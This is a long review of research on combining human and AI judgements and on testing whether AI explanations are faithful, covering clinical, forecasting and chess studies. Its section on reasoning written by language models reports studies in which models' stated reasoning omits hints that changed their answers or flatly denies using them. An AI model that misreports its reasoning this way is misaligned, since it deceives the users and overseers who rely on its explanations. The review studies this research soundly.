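A very good AI can have a lower error alone than a doctor who uses it. With the overlap back at 0.4 and τ_A raised to 2, the doctor with the AI has an error of 0.35, while the AI alone has an error of 0.333. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, leaving the decision to it will eventually be best. This holds only if doctors never learn to combine evidence better, because an ideal user of the AI never does worse than the AI alone.

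The model does not represent reasons for an output. The doctor misjudges how her evidence relates overall to the AI's, and a joint record would reveal that relation. But knowing about the overlap doesn't help a doctor who still multiplies the two together. Amin and colleagues suggest training, or displays that separate what is new in the AI's advice from what the doctor already knows.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context*, a working paper on radiology, presents a Bayesian model in which a doctor can rationally give a patient's clinical history somewhat less weight after seeing an AI's prediction. If the prediction has already made a diagnosis nearly certain, there is less uncertainty for the history to resolve.

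### When the AI's reliability is unknown

So far the doctor has known how strong the AI's evidence is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what an expert can do when she doesn't. Their expert estimates a number θ, for example the effect of a new treatment. She has a signal H and the AI has a signal A, and each is a multiple of the truth plus an error:

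H = kθ + e_H
A = mθ + e_A

The truth and the two errors are normally distributed, and the errors may be correlated. Byun and Wilder judge the expert by her squared error and scale H so that her best estimate without the AI is H.

The uncertainty set contains every situation the expert can't rule out. She knows all the variances and covariances except the covariance of A with θ, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. This assumption is realistic because a scientist can ask a language model to forecast a thousand experiments and compare its answers with her own in an afternoon, but she has to run the experiments to find out which forecasts were right.

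The expert can add some fraction b of the AI's signal to her own, making her estimate H + bA. Her expected squared error then changes by

b² Var(A) − 2b Cov(θ − H, A).

The term with b² is the cost of letting in the AI's noise. The other term is the benefit, and it depends on whether the AI's signal moves with θ − H, the part of the truth that she missed. Byun and Wilder show that

Cov(θ − H, A) = Cov(θ, A) × Var(H | θ)/Var(H) − Cov(H, A | θ).

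The ratio Var(H | θ)/Var(H) is the share of the variation in her signal that is error, and Cov(H, A | θ) is the covariance between her errors and the AI's. Let δ be the lowest value of Cov(θ, A) in the uncertainty set and γ the highest value of the error covariance. A positive weight on the AI is certain to help, whichever situation she is in, if and only if

γ < δ × Var(H | θ)/Var(H).

The largest improvement she can be sure of is the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by Var(A).

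Suppose the ratio is 0.5, δ is 0.4 and Var(A) is 1. The bound on γ is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If γ is 0.1, the gap is 0.1, the best weight b is also 0.1, and the squared error falls by at least 0.1² = 0.01. If the truth has a variance of 1, her own squared error was 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 2 percent. If γ is 0.2 or more, no positive weight is safe. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she is guaranteed some gain whenever δ is above zero.

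Because the expert knows how closely the AI's signal moves with her own, the condition simplifies to δ > Cov(H, A). Even in the worst case, the AI's signal must covary more with the truth than with her signal. In the example, these two covariances are 0.4 and 0.3.

Byun and Wilder don't compare the combined result with the AI alone, so what they call complementarity is only augmentation. They also prove the condition necessary only for positive weights. An expert who was sure the AI mostly repeated her own mistakes could in principle improve by subtracting part of its signal.

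This result concerns an AI whose reliability is unknown. Byun and Wilder also prove that an expert who knows the missing covariance gains from any AI whose signal contains information about the truth that her own doesn't. She could learn that covariance by comparing past predictions with outcomes, but such a record is hard to keep up to date because developers keep changing their models and people keep finding new uses for them.

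Byun and Wilder compared the errors in human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They also tried prompts that asked the model to reason differently from people. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only a request for contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments made the correlation negative, at −0.338. With that prompt, combining the human and AI forecasts cut the squared error to 0.00490, from 0.00524, the best achievable with the human forecasts alone.

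Forecasters and language models probably draw on much the same public information. A doctor who has talked to her patient may share fewer errors with an image classifier, so these correlations give hospitals a reason to be wary of shared errors but don't estimate how common they would be there.

Knowing an AI's track record may not change how people use it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), point out that Bayes' rule gives no single correct response to a recommendation when people don't know how it was produced, unless further assumptions are made. They showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. Participants answered once, saw an AI's prediction of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. About half learned that the AI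 was right 76 percent of the time, and that it correctly classified 83 percent of those over 21 and 70 percent of those under.

This information barely affected how far people moved towards the AI's verdict. Afterwards, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68.2 percent on average, and the uninformed group at 67.0 percent. Across both groups, participants were right 61.8 percent of the time before seeing the verdict and 66.2 percent after, while the AI alone was right 76.3 percent of the time.

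People responded strongly when the AI contradicted a firm opinion. Those who were almost sure that someone was under 21 put the probability that the person was older at 2.5 percent on average, then raised it to 31.8 percent when the AI disagreed. Bayes' rule, using the AI's published rates and assuming independence, gives only 6.6 percent. The larger shift is hard to call a mistake, though, because they may have realised that their first estimate was far too confident. The participants were also paid online volunteers judging strangers' faces, and a radiologist who uses the same tool every day has more reason to remember its error rate.

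### Two good records that don't add up

Even complete knowledge of each party's reliability isn't enough to combine their judgements well. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) assumes that each party is perfectly calibrated.

In this invented example of what can still go wrong, a radiologist and a classifier each score the same 15 patients. Their hospital averages the two scores and diagnoses the disease if the average is above 0.5. The table shows two hospitals with the same scores, but different patients turn out to be ill in each.

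| Radiologist's score | Classifier's score | Patients | Ill in hospital 1 | Ill in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In both hospitals, the radiologist gives ten patients a score of 0.9, and nine of them are ill. She gives five patients a score of 0.4, and two of them are ill. The same is true of the classifier, so both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone gets 12 of the 15 patients right. Averaging their scores gets 13 right in hospital 2, an example of synergy because it beats either alone. In hospital 1, averaging gets only 11 right. Nobody could tell which hospital they were in from the scores or the two separate track records.

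Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns participants' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some settings, do worse than the least accurate participant, unless it always follows the same participant. This applies to averaging, majority voting and following whoever is most confident.

The one exception is when a calibrated participant gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That participant is always right, so the others can safely defer. Deferring at 0.95 is not safe, because the participant may be wrong in just the cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues think this exception allows a modest but safe division of labour, in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. An example is the reviewer who can see that a man flagged as armed has no weapon.

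The theorem concerns guarantees and doesn't show that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to do better. The first requires independent predictions, which nobody can ensure when a person and an AI assess the same case. The second is to learn from data how the predictions and outcomes are related, in effect filling in the table above from past patients. This again requires a joint record but no explanation. The theorem covers only rules based solely on the scores, so it leaves open whether an expert who also knew the reasons behind a score could do better.

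### Knowing when to lean on the AI

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides cases into groups on which the expert and the algorithm have different error rates. In its example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 of a grade on average and the algorithm by 0.5.

Suppose that in half of the patients the doctors are off by 1.15 and the algorithm by 0.2, while in the other half the doctors are off by 0.35 and the algorithm by 0.8. If the doctors give their own view a weight of 25 percent in the first group and 75 percent in the second, the combined error is about 0.44 in the first group and 0.46 in the second. The average combined error is 0.45, which is lower than the average of 0.75 for the doctors alone and 0.5 for the algorithm alone.

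This result depends on the errors and weights assumed. If the doctors' errors are 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the averages are unchanged, but the same weights give a joint error of 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctors also misjudge when to rely on themselves, giving their own judgement a weight of 90 percent where they do badly and 10 percent where they do well, the joint error rises to 0.79, which is worse than the doctors do without the algorithm.

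Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy is impossible in this framework if both error rates are the same in every group, if one party is at least as good as the other in every group, or if the expert always gives herself the same weight. When the algorithm is better on average, synergy requires that

(expert's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the expert < Cov(weight on the expert, algorithm's error − expert's error).

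So the expert has to rely on her own judgement more where she has the advantage, enough to make up for being worse overall. In the successful example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. With the narrower spread of errors, the right side drops to 0.1 and the condition fails.

These results assume that, within each group, the joint error lies between the expert's and the algorithm's. That is reasonable when a doctor picks one of two answers or settles on a compromise, but it leaves out the benefit of pooling independent evidence. Averaging two unbiased, independent and equally accurate estimates halves the expected squared error, even if neither error rate varies between patients.

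Donahue and colleagues also show that synergy in this framework requires at least one group to do no better than it would with the expert alone. In the successful example, the doctors' error rises from 0.35 to 0.46 for the patients they used to grade well, and those patients might reasonably object to the new system.

Whether an algorithm's opacity is a problem depends on whether the expert can recognise the groups of cases in which it does badly. If it does badly on pictures from portable machines, she only needs to know its error rate for those pictures. But if it goes wrong when it relies on a stray mark she would never think to look for, she may need to know the reason for an individual output to tell that she should ignore it.

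An algorithm's designer can also help the expert combine a prediction with her own judgement. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models an algorithm that may recommend "hire" or "don't hire", or make no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess tested several algorithms in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that advice affects people's decisions only in cases they are unsure about. Participants who used it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone.

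This framework doesn't require the algorithm to give reasons, so the experiment counts against the strong claim that people can't achieve synergy with unexplained advice. But the task was simulated, and the experiment provides little evidence about experienced professionals who have contextual information of their own.

### What an explanation is worth

If an explanation is meant to improve decisions, its value can be measured like that of any other information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from a specific decision, with its possible actions, the unknown facts that matter and a payoff for each outcome. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker. By this measure, telling the doctor which 50 of her 100 patients had independent evidence was worth 20 more successful treatments.

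In a result that looks awkward for explainable AI, Guo and colleagues then prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from a post-hoc explanation if she already has the model's inputs and output, because the explanation is computed from them. If she has all the inputs, she doesn't even need the model's prediction, because she can work out what they imply herself.

The proof shows that an explanation can help only someone who lacks some of the inputs or can't extract all the information in them. A doctor may well be in both positions, since no radiologist can extract everything from a million pixel values. But anyone who recommends an explanation to her should be able to say whether it tells her about inputs she lacks or helps her use the ones she has.

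Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people don't already achieve unaided. The behavioural value is how much people's decisions improve when they see the explanation. In a biopsy example based on hospital records, perfect use of the available information would have raised the payoff by about a quarter. The explanations alone, which included lists of influential features and examples of similar patients, carried much less information.

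Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from the model's reasons. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Those explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, and Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the study. A large meta-analysis also found no significant average benefit from explanations.

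The same idea can be used to design explanations. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a model's prediction among its inputs. For a house price, it might show that the year of construction lowered the estimate by $7,500 and the living area raised it by $1,000. Each figure is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to every possible combination of the others. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same averaging to divide up the value that the prediction would add for an ideal decision-maker who already knew what people had guessed. The result, called ILIV-SHAP after "instance-level information value", shows which inputs give the model information that people lack.

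They tested it in a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six facts about each house, and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the facts, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales, so participants could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could understand. They added noise to the data for the six-fact AI so that the two AIs were about equally accurate.

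With the six-fact AI and no explanation, the average error fell by 5.96 percentage points between the first and second estimates. Adding ordinary SHAP figures made no real difference, as the error fell by 5.88 points. When the display also highlighted the inputs that ILIV-SHAP picked out, the error fell by 6.94 points.

This is direct evidence that an explanation can improve decisions by marking what is new to the user. It is less clear that following the AI's reasons contributed to the improvement. Participants did not know what "Feature Y" meant, so the highlighting could hardly have helped them check the AI's reasoning. More likely it helped them see when the AI had information they lacked. The method also needs a joint record, since the researchers had to collect people's unaided guesses about these houses beforehand and compare them with the true prices. The researchers acknowledge that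 they built the gap in people's knowledge into the task, so the gain of one percentage point shows what such an explanation can do in favourable conditions.

Guo and colleagues also looked for such gaps in real chest X-rays, using blood tests related to heart disease as the standard of truth. The radiologists' reports and each of the five image models they examined contained information that the other lacked, so an ideal decision-maker could do better with both than with either alone.

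## Technical tests of whether explanations describe the model

An explanation can show a doctor what a prediction adds to her own knowledge only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model made the prediction. Researchers can test faithfulness without involving doctors, by altering a model or its input and observing the effect on the output and the explanation.

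### How post-hoc methods work

Most heat maps start from gradients. A pixel's gradient is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. A model that computes 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ from two pixels has a gradient of 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second, whatever the image. In a deep network the gradients differ from image to image, but they can be computed with the same kind of calculation that adjusts the weights in training. The simplest heat map colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

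Gradients are unreliable when the score has levelled off. If a shadow has already pushed the cancer score close to 1, darkening it a little more barely changes the score, so the pixels that mattered most may get tiny gradients. The integrated gradients method handles this by fading the X-ray in from a blank image and adding up the gradients along the way. GradCAM takes coarse maps from a late stage of the network, which show where various patterns occur in the image. It weights each map by how strongly the cancer score responds to it, adds the maps together and keeps the positive values. The result highlights a blurred region instead of individual pixels.

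The house-price experiment used SHAP to divide a prediction among its inputs. SHAP and LIME are both feature attribution methods that work by removing inputs. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer from two facts, a large nodule and a history of smoking, and uses average values for any missing fact.

| Facts the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Large nodule only | 30% |
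| Smoking only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the risk. The nodule raises the risk by 20 points if it comes first and by 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30. Smoking raises it by 10 points if it comes first and by 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to the 50-point rise from 10 to 60 percent.

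LIME fits a simple additive formula to the model's predictions for altered versions of the case, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Suppose the original has a weight of nine, each version with one fact missing has a weight of three, and the version with both missing has a weight of one. The best-fitting formula then gives 35 points to the nodule and 25 to smoking. It puts this patient's risk at 58.75 percent, which is nearly right, but the risk of a patient with neither fact at −1.25 percent, which is impossible. Such errors are acceptable in LIME because it is designed to be accurate only near the original case.

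An even simpler method would delete each fact in turn and report the drop, which is 40 points for the nodule and 30 for smoking. All of these figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and none of them shows that the nodule and smoking reinforce each other, which may be what the doctor most needs to know.

### Testing heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two checks of whether a heat map describes what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A faithful heat map should look very different after either change.

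Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, failed the first check completely because its maps stayed the same no matter how many weights were randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several layers were randomized, the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared, but the outline of a bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training, and its pictures closely resembled some of the heat maps. A map that outlines the object in a photograph looks sensible even if it has nothing to do with the network.

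*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these checks depend on the task. When images contained more than one object but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because the map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, used a more demanding test on models that read pathology slides. These models cut each slide into thousands of patches and combine them into one prediction. The test removes patches one percent at a time, in the order of their heat-map scores. If the highest-scoring patches influenced the prediction most, removing them first should change it quickly, and removing the lowest-scoring patches first should change it slowly. Plotting the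 prediction as patches are removed gives one curve for each order, and the gap between the curves measures how faithfully the heat map describes the model. These models can handle any number of patches, so the test can remove patches outright. Blacking out pixels in an ordinary photograph, by contrast, can distort the result because it creates an image unlike anything in the training data.

The researchers compared six methods in 60 combinations of dataset and model. The most common heat map in this field shows "attention", the weight a model gives to each patch when combining them. Attention maps were almost always much less faithful than the three best methods, and their results resembled those of a random ordering. Maps of squared gradients also did badly, even though plain gradients had passed the 2018 checks. The method that did best on average gave the model one patch at a time and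 recorded its prediction. Even a faithful map shows only which patches mattered, not what in them the model responded to.

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, tested LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and a refinement called GradCAM++ on three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. GradCAM++ came closest to the areas pathologists had marked. With the best network it scored 0.52, meaning that the overlap made up about half of the total area that either the map or the pathologists had marked. SHAP did best on faithfulness. Masking the pixels it ranked highest lowered the network's cancer probability by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.57 for GradCAM++ and 0.44 for GradCAM. But SHAP took 14.2 seconds per image and GradCAM++ only 0.06.

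Matching pathologists is a poor test of faithfulness. If a network relied on a pen mark on the slide, a faithful map would highlight the pen mark and score badly. Da Silva also measured the match only on cancers that the networks had correctly detected, so the scores don't cover explanations of mistakes, which doctors need most. The methods partly agreed with one another, with overlaps between 0.52 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

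Some of the study's statistics are doubtful. It reports no significant difference between GradCAM++ and SHAP in how well they matched the pathologists, yet with 2,847 images the confidence intervals are far apart. Its conclusion that better classifiers produce better explanations is based on only three networks. The study also found that when a tumour filled the whole image, LIME gave every region a low weight, because masking any one region left plenty of tumour visible.

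### When explanations disagree

In image tests reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), LIME and SHAP ranked image regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for noisy copies of an image, the correlation was 0.001. The first comparison used large regions and the second used individual pixels, which may explain much of the difference.

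*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many such conflicts are unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities, as with the 30 and 40 points for the nodule. It calls a method unstable only if the method gives different results on the same case with the same settings. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, describes how a method's results can depend on what it substitutes for the parts it removes, and warns that methods that agree can all be wrong. A specialist can keep track of these choices, but a doctor who gets one coloured picture probably doesn't know which quantity it shows.

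Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4 percent of comparisons, their SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In one example, two models rate the same defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one and age in the other. Both explanations may be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But a defendant who is told that the main factor was age has learned about the model the court happened to choose, not necessarily about what makes people reoffend.

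### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin reasons that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it reproduced everything the model computed, nobody would need the model. If an explanation is right 90 percent of the time, the user can't tell whether it is wrong in the present case.

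This shows that explanations are incomplete, but they can still be useful, since it can be enough to know whether a classifier relied on an old shadow. Rudin makes the stronger point that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the formula could have fitted well even if COMPAS used only those two.

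Rudin also thinks opacity makes it hard to combine a score with outside information. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know it was left out. A published model or a list of inputs would make the omission obvious. Complexity also causes errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person, and if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

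Her alternative is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this was about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm found the rules by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The comparison shows little about deep learning, however, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

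She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models let her team find and correct errors in the data, which helped far more than the choice of algorithm. She also expects good simple models to exist more generally, because many different models usually fit limited data about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely at least one is simple.

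Later tests partly support Rudin. An additive model uses a separate curve to convert each fact about a patient into a value, then adds up the values. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. One type of additive model was among the best at predicting quantities. Methods that keep models very small took much longer to train, which is consistent with Rudin's warning that finding a good simple model can take a lot of computation.

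Opaque models have also improved on tabular data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets and found that large pretrained models, which are opaque, did best on the smaller datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026), its developers' report on a newer model of this kind, ranks a version of it above all existing methods on the same benchmark. TabArena ranks models by how often they beat each other. A model with a 400-point lead over another wins about 91 percent of their comparisons, but each win could be by a tiny margin. A hospital therefore can't use the ranking to work out how many correct predictions it would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

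A model that counts as interpretable may still be hard to read. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that additive models that also include pairs of facts can contain shapes too jagged to check against medical knowledge. Koike restricted each shape to a smooth bump and came close to the jagged models' accuracy on six datasets. The interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) beat the usual interpretable models on nearly all of its test datasets and often matched opaque ones. This supports Rudin's programme, but it also means the usual interpretable models were less accurate than an interpretable model can be.

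For images, Rudin's main example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities, so the comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation added afterward. These networks were roughly as accurate as the networks they were built from. But a deep network computes the similarities, so a person can see that it treats two patches as alike without knowing why.

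Interpretable and opaque models are harder to compare on medical images. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports a comparison of ways to predict breast cancer over five years. Mirai, an opaque model that reads mammograms, would give a woman who later develops cancer a higher score than one who doesn't 67 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a traditional risk score. The two use different information, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal that people should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision only after proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. That may be reasonable when the data is a table of facts about defendants, but the proof would be very difficult for X-rays. No list of rules can summarise a patient's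 notes nearly as well as a language model.

### Reasons written by language models

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, and a doctor can read and dispute it. Attribution methods are of limited help in checking whether this reasoning describes what produced the answer, because they often identify different words as important even for the same model and text, as *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) notes.

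Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding hints to questions. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. The test measures how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint in these cases.

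In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. In the other cases, the models usually argued for the hinted answer as though there had been no hint. These unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so length and detail don't indicate that an explanation is faithful.

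The evaluation group METR replied later that year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It gave models hints they could use only by working through several steps, and the written reasoning almost always revealed the hints. This suggests that written reasoning is more dependable when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long dose calculation, than when a single cue is enough.

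Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from about 40 to about 90 percent. Asking models directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) found that models denied using hints even when the instructions allowed them to use hints and asked about unusual content in the question. The tests also cover only influences that researchers planted, so nobody would know to check whether a stray remark in a patient's notes had swayed a diagnosis.

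### Looking inside the network

Other researchers study the network's internal calculations directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation was plausible but did not match the calculation they had traced. Anthropic said at the time that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

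Researchers have made similar progress with medical models. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues combined one of their more faithful heat maps with measurements of the tissue, and found that models used several strategies to predict viral infection from slides of head and neck cancers. By late 2026 developers could use such methods to investigate particular behaviours, but a radiologist still couldn't routinely get a full and faithful account of why a deep network gave an X-ray a score of 0.87.

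Experts may be able to learn from an opaque model without such an account. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be found in its network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

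They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they took the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred and some worse sequences it had considered. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ its activity along a worse one. This produced many candidates, most of them useless. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it improved on new positions of the same kind. Their teachability step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then discarded another 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them too well.

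Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

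In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance justified this seemingly wasted move because it weakened the black king's protection, so White could later give up the queen for a lasting advantage. Without it, White would have been losing.

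The study was small and had no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though players this strong do that anyway. No one explained the concepts in words, and the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as a trainee radiologist learns from old X-rays with known diagnoses, and could then look for similar ideas without AlphaZero's help.

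## Experiments comparing decisions with and without explanations

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without its examples. Most experiments on explanations do have one. They compare the decisions of participants who see only an AI's advice with those of participants who see the same advice and an explanation. If opacity worsens joint decisions, the participants who see explanations should do better.

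### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. These are in units of Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

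On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy on average. Experiments that offered explanations did not differ significantly from the rest on either measure, and neither did experiments that showed the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and confidence displays.

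Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI beat people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. If they are right, skill can provide some of the help that explanations are meant to give.

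Comparing experiments that provided explanations with others that didn't can hide a real effect, because those with explanations may have used harder tasks or weaker AI. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) analyzed 11 comparisons from experiments that tested AI advice both with and without explanations. On average, explanations improved accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The true effect in another such study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations may therefore help in some conditions and do harm in others, even though the average effect was near zero.

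### Learning from the right answers

One such condition may be whether people find out if they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never learned which were correct. Only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback, telling participants the right answer as they went along.

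Experiments that gave explanations without feedback showed negative synergy (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Those that gave both tended to show positive synergy (g = 0.3), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Among experiments with explanations, the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it made none. Among experiments without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered.

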